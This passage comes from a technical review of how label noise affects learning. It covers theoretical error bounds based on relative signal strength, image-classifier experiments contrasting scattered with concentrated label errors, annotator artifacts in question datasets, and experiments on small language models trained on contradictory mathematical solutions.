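Their proof also uses two worlds with identical data. The correct label is always "yes" for input *a* and "no" for input *c*, and only *b* differs between the worlds. With ρ = 0.4, the correct label of *b* is "yes" 62.5% of the time in the first world and 37.5% in the second. Annotators change 20% of the "yes" labels on *b* to "no" in the first world, and 20% of the "no" labels to "yes" in the second. In both worlds, *b* ends up with equal numbers of each label, so the learner has to guess which world it is in. The anchor points *a* and *c* don't help,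 because the flip rates there give no information about the flip rates at *b*.

For training that ignores the noise, Im and Grigas prove that the lasting gap between its error rate and that of the best available rule is at most 3ρ. The upper and lower limits match only in that both are proportional to ρ. At ρ = 0.1 they allow a lasting loss anywhere between 0.6% and 30%, and at ρ = 0.4 the upper limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Random flips at a uniform 5% rate also have ρ = 0.1 but leave no lasting loss, so ρ alone can't separate harmful noise from harmless noise.

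### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues replace this single number with relative signal strength, which varies from input to input. It measures how clearly the noisy labels favour the right answer at a given input, compared with how clearly the clean labels do. For each class *j*, they subtract the noisy probability of *j* from the highest noisy class probability, then divide by the same difference for the clean labels. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios, with 0/0 counted as infinite.

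Suppose the clean label at some input is always class 2, and the noisy label is class 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. The noise reduces class 2's lead over class 1 from 100 percentage points to 30, and its lead over class 3 from 100 to 50. The relative signal strength is the smaller of the two ratios, 0.3. If the noisy label is instead always class 3, then for *j* = 3 the noisy difference is 0 and the clean difference is 1, so the strength is 0. The strength is also 0 wherever the noisy labels favour a wrong answer, by any margin.

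With two classes and certain clean labels, random flips at rate η leave the right label with probability 1−η and the wrong one with probability η. The relative signal strength is the difference, 1−2η, which is the factor that shrank the customs official's gap. It is the same where clean labels are uncertain, because random flips shrink the gap between the two classes' probabilities by the same proportion at every input. The strength is 0.35 in Case A and 0 in Case B.

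Let ε be the share of inputs whose relative signal strength is at most some chosen level κ. For a model trained on *n* examples as if the labels were all correct, Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected error rate exceeds the best possible by at most

ε + a term that shrinks as (1/κ)√(*V*/*n*)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. *V* is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to several classes and measures how flexible the model is. The proof gives up on the weak inputs and counts every prediction there as an error, which adds at most ε. Elsewhere, a lead in the clean labels is less than 1/κ times as large as the corresponding lead in the noisy labels. Any excess error that the model makes by the standard of the noisy labels can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/κ when someone measures it against clean ones. More data drives the noisy excess to zero in the ordinary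 way. Keeping the second term constant takes 1/κ² times as many examples, which for random flips is Angluin and Laird's 1/(1−2η)².

Zhu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method trained only on the noisy labels can get below

(*K*−1)ε/*K* + a term that shrinks as (1/κ)√(1/*n*)

The floor comes from inputs where the noisy labels always give class 1 and the correct class could equally well be any of the *K*. Those labels contain no information about the correct class, so a learner can do no better than guess, and it will be wrong a fraction (*K*−1)/*K* of the time. The remaining gap between the two floors exists because the learner doesn't know which inputs have misleading labels. If it did, it could ignore those labels and guess at random, which with two classes would halve its losses on those inputs.

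The definition of ε includes inputs where the right answer is only narrowly the most common label, although enough data would eventually reveal the right answer for those. Zhu and colleagues refine the upper bound by assuming that such narrow margins are suitably rare. The floor then equals the share of inputs where the noisy labels favour a wrong answer.

### Two datasets compared

Suppose two datasets contain photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and each photograph has one correct label. In the first, annotators flip 30% of the labels at random. In the second, they label every poodle a cat and everything else correctly. Poodles make up 10% of the photographs, so the first dataset has three times as many errors.

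With random flips, the relative signal strength is 0.4 everywhere and ε is 0. In the poodle dataset, the strength is 1 for 90% of the pictures and 0 for the poodles, so ε is 10%. With *V* set to 10 and the unknown constants and logarithmic factors set to 1, the upper bounds are as follows.

| Training examples | 30% random flips | Every poodle labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
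| 100,000 | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% |

The percentages would depend on the constants, but the overall pattern would not. Random flips do more harm when data are scarce, and here the two columns cross at about 2,250 examples. After that, random flips matter less and less, while the mislabeled poodles remain a problem because each new poodle picture has the same wrong label and makes the model more confident that poodles are cats.

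The result depends on which label is more common on poodles. If the annotators had labelled a random 45% of the poodles "cat", the relative signal strength would be 0.1. The model would eventually learn to call poodles dogs, though it could need around a hundred times as many poodle examples as with clean labels. If they had labelled 55% of the poodles "cat", the full 10% error floor would return.

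The upper bound also assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the best rule for the noisy labels, which here includes the exception for poodles. A cruder model that couldn't tell poodles from other dogs would correctly label them all as dogs if the other dogs outnumbered the poodles. So a model that can't represent the false rule may do better than the bound suggests, although its crudeness will probably cause errors elsewhere.

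### How far the theorems reach

Kearns and Li, Im and Grigas, and Zhu and colleagues prove worst-case lower bounds on error. Their results show that some learning problem exists on which every method has at least that much error, not that every problem with the same noise level is that hard. In the worst cases, the correct labels for other inputs give no clue about the mislabeled ones. In practice, poodles look like other dogs, and a learner with some reason to expect similar animals to have the same label could use that resemblance.

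The results for random, class-dependent and input-dependent noise assume that the examples are independent draws. They cover systematic errors that follow a rule tied to the input, like the poodle labels, but not errors that cluster for other reasons, such as a tired annotator's assorted mistakes in one afternoon's batch. When many examples share an author, it seems reasonable to treat *n* as closer to the effective sample size, but none of these theorems justifies that step. Kearns and Li come closer to covering clusters, noting that their results also hold when the adversary may alter any fixed fraction of the sample, which includes bursts of errors from equipment that fails repeatedly for a short time. This holds only in the model where errors of any kind limit accuracy.

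Language models fit the theory less well than classifiers do, because immunity to random label errors protects only the most probable answer, and a language model that samples also gives less probable ones.

A noisy label source can be closer to the true probabilities than another source but less useful for finding the top answer, as an example by Zhu and colleagues shows. The clean probabilities of three classes are 5%, 70% and 25%. One noisy source gives 25%, 70% and 5%, and another gives 10%, 60% and 30%. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance that cross-entropy training reduces, the second source is more than ten times closer to the truth (0.03 against 0.32). But the first has slightly higher relative signal strength (0.69 against 0.67), so it gives slightly better guidance about which class is most probable.

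Kearns and Li prove that even random errors set a limit of *e*/(1+*e*) when the learner receives examples of only one class and knows only an upper bound on the noise rate. A learner that sees only mushrooms labeled edible can't tell a rare edible kind from a recurring mistake, whereas one that also sees mushrooms labeled poisonous can check whether that kind turns up more often among the edible. A text corpus is somewhat similar, because it consists mostly of statements that someone asserted, with few marked as false. But the theorem concerns yes-or-no classification, so the comparison is only suggestive.

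For a learner who has only noisy labels and must be ready for any pattern of errors, ignoring the noise is close to the best possible strategy. Im and Grigas show this for two classes, and Zhu and colleagues show it for any number. Priebe and colleagues conjecture that for general noise, methods that use the noisy data, for example to estimate the structure of the errors, will beat methods that disregard those data. Such an estimate helps if the errors have the assumed structure, as in class-dependent noise with anchor points, but that assumption comes from outside the noisy labels, as does a small set of verified labels.

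The result that ignoring noise is near-optimal does not carry over to large networks trained from scratch on noisy labels. Such a network can be so flexible that *V* exceeds *n*, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Zhu and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in this way and found that its accuracy fell as the label noise increased. They then trained only a linear classifier, using features from networks that had not been trained on the noisy labels. The classifier's accuracy barely changed as the noise increased and depended mainly on the quality of the features.

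Zhu and colleagues also tested the linear classifier on small photographs labelled by people. In the noisiest version of the ten-class set, 40% of the labels were wrong, yet the classifier was right on 95.7% of new photographs, slightly below the 96.3% of the best specialized method in their comparison. On a hundred-class set it reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best specialized method. To see why the errors did so little damage, they trained one linear classifier on the clean labels and one on the noisy labels, and used the two classifiers' predictions to estimate each photograph's relative signal strength. They conjecture that the noisy labels favoured a wrong answer for at most 4% of the photographs.

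## Scattered and concentrated label errors in classifier experiments

Learning theory guarantees little about the large, flexible networks that developers train from scratch. Most of the evidence about them comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt some labels in a standard image dataset, train a network on it, and test the network on new, correctly labeled images. The best-known experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than today's. In these experiments, the share of wrong labels mattered less than which images had them. A network usually learns a wrong label only if that label is more common than the right one among similar images.

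These experiments often use the same few image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has similar photographs in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand.

### Predictions follow the labels of similar pictures

Before a network assigns probabilities to labels, it turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Drory and colleagues found that the probabilities for a new picture roughly match the mix of labels on training pictures with similar features. In one test they replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels with labels drawn at random from all ten classes. Among the training pictures with features similar to a typical frog's, about 73% should then still be labeled "frog" (the untouched 70%, plus 3% that happened to draw the right label again), and about 3% should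 have each of the other labels. The network's probabilities for new pictures were close to these figures.

Drory and colleagues also compared the network's probabilities directly with the labels of each picture's nearest neighbours, and the two were usually similar. But they chose the neighbourhood size between 10 and 300 that gave the best match for each picture, so the agreement looks closer than it would with one fixed size.

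They then worked out how often a vote among *K* neighbours gives the right answer. Let γ be the share of labels that the noise replaces, *C*ₖ the share of neighbours whose true class is *k*, and *P*(*j*|*k*) the probability that a replaced label changes from *k* to *j*. A neighbour then has label *j* with probability

*q*ⱼ = (1−γ)·*C*ⱼ + γ·Σₖ *P*(*j*|*k*)·*C*ₖ

The first term covers neighbours that kept a correct label *j*, and the second covers those that received *j* from the noise. If the neighbours' labels are independent draws, the probability of any particular split of the vote, with *n*₁ votes for label 1, *n*₂ for label 2 and so on, is

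*K*! / (*n*₁!·*n*₂!·…) · *q*₁^*n*₁ · *q*₂^*n*₂ · …

Adding up this probability over every split in which the right label has the most votes gives the expected accuracy.

Suppose that all 11 neighbours of a new picture truly belong to its class, and that each has a 40% chance of a wrong label. If the wrong label is always the same one, the neighbours' vote is right about 75% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong labels, the vote is right about 98% of the time. Using more neighbours helps in both cases. With 101, the vote is right about 98% of the time even when the wrong label is always the same.

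Real networks' accuracy roughly followed the curves from this formula. When all the errors in a class had the same wrong label, accuracy held up until the error rate approached 50%, compared with nearly 90% for uniform noise. Drory and colleagues stopped training early because a network trained too long may memorize wrong labels and lose its resistance to them.

### A hundred random labels for each correct one

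In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues tested much higher rates of random error by adding randomly labelled copies of pictures to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a network trained on 100 random labels for every clean one still recognized more than 90% of new digits. Each picture had about 11 correct labels, including about 10 that were right by chance, and about 10 labels for each wrong digit. On CIFAR-10, the best network exceeded 85% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five random labels per clean one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

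These networks had plenty of correct examples to learn from, because the added noise did not replace any. They needed more clean examples as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

Learning theory predicts that the number of clean examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to 1+α, where α is the number of random labels per clean one. The random labels shrink the right label's lead to 1/(1+α) of its original size, so the total number of examples needed should grow as (1+α)², and only one example in 1+α is clean. Going from ten random labels per clean one to fifty would then require 4.6 times as many clean examples, close to the fivefold increase that Rolnick and colleagues observed.

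Larger batches also made the networks more tolerant of random labels, as expected if the gradients from those labels cancel out. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch by changing the loss function, accuracy on MNIST did not fall as the noise increased.

Another MNIST experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, varied how unevenly the wrong digits were distributed. The settings ranged from all wrong digits being equally common to the most common wrong digit appearing as often as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. It made little difference whether networks easily confuse those two digits.

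### Tipping points

Oyen and colleagues calculated the error rate at which a wrong label overtakes the right one. Suppose each picture has one correct label, a share ε of the labels is wrong, and the errors are divided evenly among *s* wrong labels. The right label then has a share of 1−ε, and each wrong one has ε/*s*. The two are equal when 1−ε = ε/*s*, which gives

ε = *s*/(*s*+1)

Uniform noise over *c* classes spreads errors across *s* = *c*−1 wrong labels, so the tipping point is the (*c*−1)/*c* limit from learning theory, or 90% with ten classes. If all the errors in a class go to one wrong label, the tipping point is 50% regardless of the number of classes. The tipping point is 92% in Case A, where the wrong documents contained twelve different answers, and 50% in Case B, where they all contained the same one. The error rate is 60% in both cases, which is below the tipping point in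 Case A and above it in Case B.

Oyen and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results with CleanLab, a method that removes training examples whose labels look wrong.

| Wrong labels per class | Tipping point | Accuracy at 20% errors | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 83% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 86% | 73% | 8% |
| 5 | 83% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 51% |

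Accuracy falls slowly as the error rate rises to the tipping point, then collapses. With five wrong labels, it has already dropped to 51% at an error rate of 80%, just below the tipping point, because the right label's lead is by then very small. Two of the accuracies are below the 10% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the network learned the wrong labels as if they were right. Three other methods for handling noisy labels also failed at high error rates, and none could recover a class once the right label was no longer the most common.

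### Errors concentrated in one region

The share of wrong labels in a dataset can be far below the tipping point overall but above it within some groups of similar examples. Drory and colleagues sorted the pictures in each MNIST class into clusters with similar features, then gave every picture in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of the labels wrong in this way, the network's accuracy fell to about 80%, compared with nearly 100% when the same share of errors was scattered at random.

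The nearest-neighbour picture explains the 80%. Nearly every new digit has neighbours that are either all clean or all mislabeled. If new digits are spread over the clusters in the same way as the training digits, a share γ of them will have mislabeled neighbours and be misclassified, so accuracy is about 1−γ.

Mislabeling a whole cluster uses more errors than necessary, since mislabeling just over half of it is enough to change the plurality answer. So in principle, wrong labels on 20% of the data could reverse the answer for almost 40% of new pictures, if whoever placed them knew exactly which pictures the network treats as similar.

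Oyen and colleagues looked for especially harmful patterns of label errors in small artificial datasets, where they knew the true probability of each class at every point. The worst pattern gave the clearest examples, those far from the boundaries between classes, the label of the next most likely class. It caused significant damage when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. Errors near a boundary did less harm because the correct label is least certain there and a classifier has less accuracy to lose. When they gave every example the same chance of an error and let the features determine only which wrong label appeared, the results were indistinguishable from those of class-dependent noise, so the location of the errors mattered more than which wrong label appeared.

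Their tests on real photographs gave milder results. They chose the wrong labels by comparing each picture with the average appearance of other classes, without seeking the most harmful pattern. Averaged over their four methods and three levels of spread, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.2% with input-dependent errors at a 20% rate, against 88.5% with class-dependent ones. At a 40% rate the gap was one percentage point. Dependence on the input does little harm by itself unless it makes a wrong label more common than the right one for some inputs.

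### Networks can also memorize random labels

All these results concern new pictures, but a network can learn any label error in the pictures it trains on. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes standard networks that easily fitted training sets with entirely random labels. Their accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance, because the labels had no relation to the pictures. A network that labels new pictures correctly despite random errors in its training set may still give the wrong label for a mislabeled picture it trained on, even when it correctly labels new pictures that resemble it.

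Memorizing wrong labels can also make a network misclassify new inputs, as happened with the cats in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment. Drory and colleagues avoided much of this by stopping training early, which works because networks tend to fit correct labels before random ones.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same CIFAR-10 pictures with the same random labels, each starting from different random parameters. After training, all 20 agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures they disagreed more and more as each became more confident, and their labels for a given picture were spread evenly over the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set. The random labels had therefore taught the networks no common rule for new pictures. A systematic error would presumably have led all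 20 to make similar mistakes on new pictures, though Attri and Guth did not test one.

They also measured how many times a network had to see each picture before it fitted 95% of the training labels. As the dataset grew, this number approached about 10 for true labels and about 35 for random ones. This gap helps explain why early stopping works. The networks were small, and the labels in each dataset were either all true or all random, so the results are weaker evidence about datasets that mix the two.

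*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on random labels still learned useful features when they were trained with data augmentation, which adds altered versions of each picture. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explores a related hypothesis, that some inner layers retain much more information about the true labels than the network's final answers reveal.

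### Errors by paid annotators

Researchers made the errors in these experiments on purpose. To study natural errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the training photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three different workers labelled each CIFAR-10 photograph. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote 9.0% of the time. For a harder test, they also made a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, so that 40.2% of its labels are wrong.

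These figures show that the workers' errors were correlated. If the workers had erred independently at the same rates on every photograph, at least one of them would have been wrong on about 44% of photographs, and the majority would have been wrong on at most 8.3%. In fact, the errors fell on fewer photographs, and the majority was wrong more often. This modest difference is what one would expect if some photographs are hard for everyone.

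Wei and colleagues then tested whether the errors depended on the photograph or only on its class. They compared the workers' labels with artificial labels that had the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but with the errors placed at random within each class. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that both sets of errors followed the same pattern, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

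| Labels used for training | Accuracy with workers' errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 9% wrong | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| "Worst" set, 40% wrong | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The same network reached 92.9% when trained on the correct labels. Each row compares equal numbers of errors between the same pairs of classes, so the 9-point gap in the second row must come from which photographs the workers mislabeled. Wei and colleagues attribute it to misleading or ambiguous pictures. They found the network memorized workers' wrong labels more readily than artificial ones.

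Some of the lost accuracy was recoverable, which suggests that in most cases the workers' wrong labels did not outnumber the correct ones among similar images. Divide-Mix, a more elaborate training method, reached 92.6% accuracy on the worst set, almost the same as with artificial errors. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier did better on the same labels. With standard training on CIFAR-100, accuracy differed by only 1.2 points between workers' errors and artificial ones.

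For a few CIFAR-100 classes, however, workers chose one particular wrong label more often than the right one, as they did for photographs of pine trees, shrews and streetcars. Other apparent errors were defensible, such as the label "man" on photographs of a man holding a flatfish, which the original dataset labels "flatfish".

### Errors from web searches

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) found that label errors from web searches did less harm than random ones. They searched Google Images for each class name, had three to five people check every result, and kept the pictures that didn't match the name. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the correct training pictures with these mislabeled ones. For comparison, they randomly changed the labels on the same shares of the original pictures.

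Networks trained from scratch on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes averaged 64.9% accuracy across the noise levels with web errors and 58.3% with random errors. On photographs of 196 car models, the averages were 77.7% and 53.8%. When the networks had already trained on clean ImageNet data, the advantage with web errors disappeared on the ImageNet photographs (81.6%, against 82.3% with random errors) but remained at about 12 points on the cars.

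Wei and colleagues changed the labels on existing photographs, so a mislabeled truck still had other trucks as neighbours and counted against the right answer for them. Jiang and colleagues instead replaced the photographs under existing labels. The new picture often showed something outside the list of classes, and it tended to resemble the class it was labeled as. A picture of an unlisted object has few close neighbours among the test pictures, so it rarely affects a vote, and one that resembles its labeled class may even support the right answer.

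An experiment by Rolnick and colleagues supports this explanation. They added CIFAR-100 photographs with random CIFAR-10 labels to a CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy dropped about half as much as when they added mislabeled CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding pictures of pure static with random labels did not lower accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation, but their design can't isolate it because, as Oyen and colleagues point out, using web pictures also changes what kind of pictures the network sees. The web errors were also harder to counteract. When half the training pictures had wrong labels, a method that Jiang and colleagues designed for noisy labels improved accuracy by 16.3% under random errors but by only 2.4% under web errors.

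### When the model learns the annotator

Annotators often write training examples as well as label them, and their habits can then become part of the data even if every label is correct. Suppose one worker writes hundreds of multiple-choice questions and tends to make the right answer the longest. A model can score well on her questions by picking the longest answer but fail on questions other people wrote.

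Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for such effects with BERT, an early language model. They used three datasets written by paid workers: OpenBookQA, which has science questions, CommonsenseQA, which has questions about everyday knowledge, and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Giving the model the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy on all three datasets. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, but the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. The model could also identify the most prolific writers of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA from the text alone.

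To see whether the model relied on such habits, Geva and colleagues trained it on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from others. For all five groups of new writers they tried on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size. The new writers' questions might have been harder, so they ran another test with the most prolific writers. They moved 10% to 30% of one writer's questions into the training set, keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, which should not have happened if the questions were just harder.

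The effect was much weaker on MNLI. Accuracy on new writers fell in some tests and rose in others, and adding a writer's examples to the training set barely helped. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MNLI is larger and less dominated by a few writers. It has about 400,000 examples from 380 writers, while OpenBookQA has about 5,500 from 84 writers, and one writer wrote 24% of the OpenBookQA examples.

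## Language models trained on text that contradicts itself

In the classifier experiments, wrong labels did lasting harm mainly where they outnumbered the right label among similar pictures. Web text poses a related problem, because documents often give different answers to the same question and nothing marks the correct one. If training makes a model favour true answers more than their share of the documents would predict, perhaps because true answers are more consistent with each other, the model could become more accurate than its sources.

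Krestnikov tested this possibility on text whose errors he controlled. The first version of his paper, from March 2026, reported a strong preference for correct answers whenever the errors were random. The current version includes experiments from August 2026, uses a stricter measure, and reports a much weaker preference.

### A corpus with two answers to every problem

Krestnikov wrote a program that generates four types of mathematical problem (multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation) with worked solutions, and checked them with algebra software. His main corpus contains 5,000 problems. Each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format, so frequency and layout don't indicate which solution is correct.

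One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6*x* + 15, then subtracts 4*x* to get 2*x* + 15. With random errors, a wrong solution has a mistake at one step and ends with an answer such as 2*x* + 11, and the mistake is unrelated to the one in the next problem. With a coherent false rule, every wrong solution to a given type of problem contains the same mistake. For brackets, the rule is *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 6*x* + 5 and then 2*x* + 5.

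He trained transformers from scratch on these texts, in four main sizes of 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters, all smaller than the smallest GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019. He also built a second corpus, which he calls the standard one, where each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The right and wrong methods therefore appear on different problems.

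### Two ways to measure a preference

The first version of the paper relied on pair accuracy, the percentage of problems on which the model gives a higher probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. A model with no preference scores 50% against a single false rule.

A model with no preference for correct answers can score far higher against random errors than against systematic ones. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among five wrong answers. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. It therefore ranks the correct answer above each wrong one, even though the wrong answers have a combined probability of 50%.

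The current version therefore uses what it calls the aggregate share. Krestnikov wrote the program that makes the errors, so he could list every wrong answer it might have produced for a problem. He then calculated

aggregate share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong answer))

where the sum runs over the whole list. When half of the solutions are correct, a model that copies frequencies has an aggregate share of 50%, however many forms the errors take.

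| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, frequencies copied | 50% | 50% | 50% (a tie) | 50% |
| Five wrong answers, frequencies copied | 50% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Five wrong answers, model leans towards errors | 25% | 15% | 100% | 25% |

In the last row, the model puts three quarters of its probability on errors and still has perfect pair accuracy. A model that copies the frequencies in the 1,000 documents of Cases A and B has an aggregate share of 40% in both cases, but its pair accuracy is 100% in Case A, which has twelve wrong answers, and 0% in Case B, which has one.

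Pair accuracy still helps predict the answers a user would see. A model in the last row would answer correctly under greedy decoding, because the correct answer is the most probable one. Pair accuracy shows whether the correct answer is more probable than a particular wrong one, which is easy to achieve when errors are scattered, while the aggregate share shows whether training gave the truth more weight than its frequency in the text.

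### A modest preference against random errors

Krestnikov found a preference for the truth in the main corpus only at the largest of the four sizes.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, main corpus | Aggregate share, main corpus | Aggregate share, standard corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

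The model with 86 million parameters has a pair accuracy of 87% and an aggregate share of 59%. The model with 26 million parameters has an even higher pair accuracy but gives most of its probability to wrong answers.

The low shares of the small models do not show that they prefer errors, because a model that has not learned the mathematics spreads probability over many answers, most of them wrong. To measure this effect, Krestnikov trained models on a similar corpus with no false solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small model could therefore have some preference for the truth that the measure misses, but a share clearly above 50% is hard to explain by incompetence.

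He also tested larger models, of up to 474 million parameters, on problems that did not appear in training. This experiment used 500,000 texts, and he compared only answers of equal length, because longer answers tend to receive lower probabilities. The share rose from 15% at 3.5 million parameters to 46% at 86 million and 49% at 202 million. Two models with the newer Qwen3 design exceeded one half, with 56.8% at 418 million parameters and 54.9% at 474 million. A model of about the same size with the older GPT-2 design reached 51.2%, with one run slightly above 50% and another at 50.1%. The preference therefore depends on the network's design as well as its size. It also depends on the choice of problems, since the 474-million-parameter model's share was 49.6% when answers of all lengths were included.

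When random errors outnumbered correct solutions, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct ones more weight than their frequency in the training data, but it gave most of its probability to errors. With two errors for every correct solution, it gave the correct solutions 41% of the probability, compared with 33% for a model that copied frequencies. With four errors for every correct solution, the shares were 31% and 20%. These results come from two training runs and, again, from answers of equal length.

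Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 problems by greedy decoding. After training with random errors, the 3.5-million-parameter models solved 30.5% correctly, compared with 20.8% after training with a coherent false rule. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 52.8% and 35.6%. The largest models solved no multi-step arithmetic problems because they could not carry digits reliably. The gap was widest on factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%. Cases A and B predict such a gap even for a model that only copies frequencies, so the practical advantage of random errors does not depend on whether training favours the truth.

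### No preference against a coherent false rule

When all the wrong solutions of a type followed one false rule, the aggregate share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at the four main model sizes. The shortfall from 50% seems to come largely from the false solutions being slightly shorter. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In the experiment with larger models, it stayed between 49.4% and 52.4% from 3.5 to 474 million parameters and, unlike the share against random errors, didn't rise with size.

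A coherent rule makes about three steps wrong in each solution, while a random error affects one. When random errors affected the same number of steps as the coherent rule, pair accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 47.2% for the coherent rule, so the number of wrong steps does not explain the contrast. The contrast could still arise because the random errors were split among many forms.

A single false rule offers only one wrong answer per problem, so pair accuracy is a fair measure there. It also shows what happens when the false rule is more common than the correct one. In the standard corpus, with 3.5 million parameters, the models preferred the false rule increasingly often:

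| Share of solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A model that learned the frequencies perfectly would prefer the false solution in every pair once the false rule passed 50%. The small models followed this pattern imperfectly, and the tipping point is the same as for classifiers when all the errors in a class carry one wrong label. With random errors in 90% of the solutions, the models still chose the correct solution in 59.9% of comparisons. Random errors are split among many different wrong solutions, which can produce this result on its own, so it is not evidence that the models prefer the truth.

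False rules could go uncorrected even when they contradicted each other. In one condition, addition came out one too high and subtraction two too low, and pair accuracy was still 49.0%. Errors that contradicted other mathematics may have been easier to correct. When Krestnikov added checks from another kind of mathematics to problems solved by a false rule, pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million. He did not measure the aggregate share in that condition, so it is unknown how much of the rise reflects a real preference.

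Krestnikov reports one measured exception to his result. It comes from a separate set of corpora in which he varied how complicated the false answers were. The simplest case had one false rule and one false answer per problem. Models trained on it gave the correct answer 62.6% of the probability at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million. So a model can favor the correct answer even when the false rule is perfectly consistent, presumably because some false rules are harder for a network to learn than others.

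### When the model can predict the wrong answer

Unlike random errors, a coherent rule produces a single wrong answer per problem, and the model can predict that answer. Krestnikov tried to separate these two properties with what he calls a learnable selector. The problems are multiplications, and each false answer is the true product plus one of ten fixed offsets. In the simplest version, one digit of the problem determines which offset applies.

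Suppose the last digit of the first number determines the error, and a 4 adds 7 to the correct answer. Then 14 × 6 always has the false answer 91 instead of 84, and 24 × 3 always has 79 instead of 72. The errors vary across the corpus, as random ones would, but a model that learns which digit matters and memorizes the ten offsets can predict every error.

He made the selector harder to learn by making it depend on two or three digits. In another version, the selector chose from all the wrong answers that the random errors used, about 17 per problem, and no model learned it. To measure how well the models had learned each selector, he compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the one wrong answer the selector picks. If a model has not learned the selector, it spreads half of its probability over ten wrong answers, 5% each, so the correct answer gets 50 / (50 + 5), or about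 91%, of the two answers' combined probability. If it has learned the selector completely and reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the correct answer gets 50%.

| What decides the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters | If not learned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 65.1% | 63.8% | 91% |
| Two digits | 88.6% | not tested | 91% |
| Three digits | 91.6% | not tested | 91% |
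| Choice from the full list | 92.9% | 93.0% | about 94% |

The models partly learned the one-digit selector and barely learned the others. Accordingly, the aggregate share fell below 50% with the one-digit selector and rose back to about 50% as the selector depended on more digits. With random errors, answers of equal length and the Qwen3 design, the share was above 50%. Krestnikov reports replicating his findings in models of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, though each was trained on less than half of its corpus.

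A further control chose each wrong answer by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way, to the numbers in the problem. The same problem would always have received the same wrong answer, so the errors were systematic by the usual definition. But the models could not compute the hash for a new problem, so the errors acted as random noise. The aggregate share was 49.1%, almost the same as the 49.6% for random errors.

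The experiment suggests that predictability matters more than variety but does not prove it, because the random and learnable corpora used different problems. A share below 50% might also mean that the models were less confident in the correct answer, not that they preferred the false one. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the wrong answer that the selector picked.

### Wikipedia with its names exchanged

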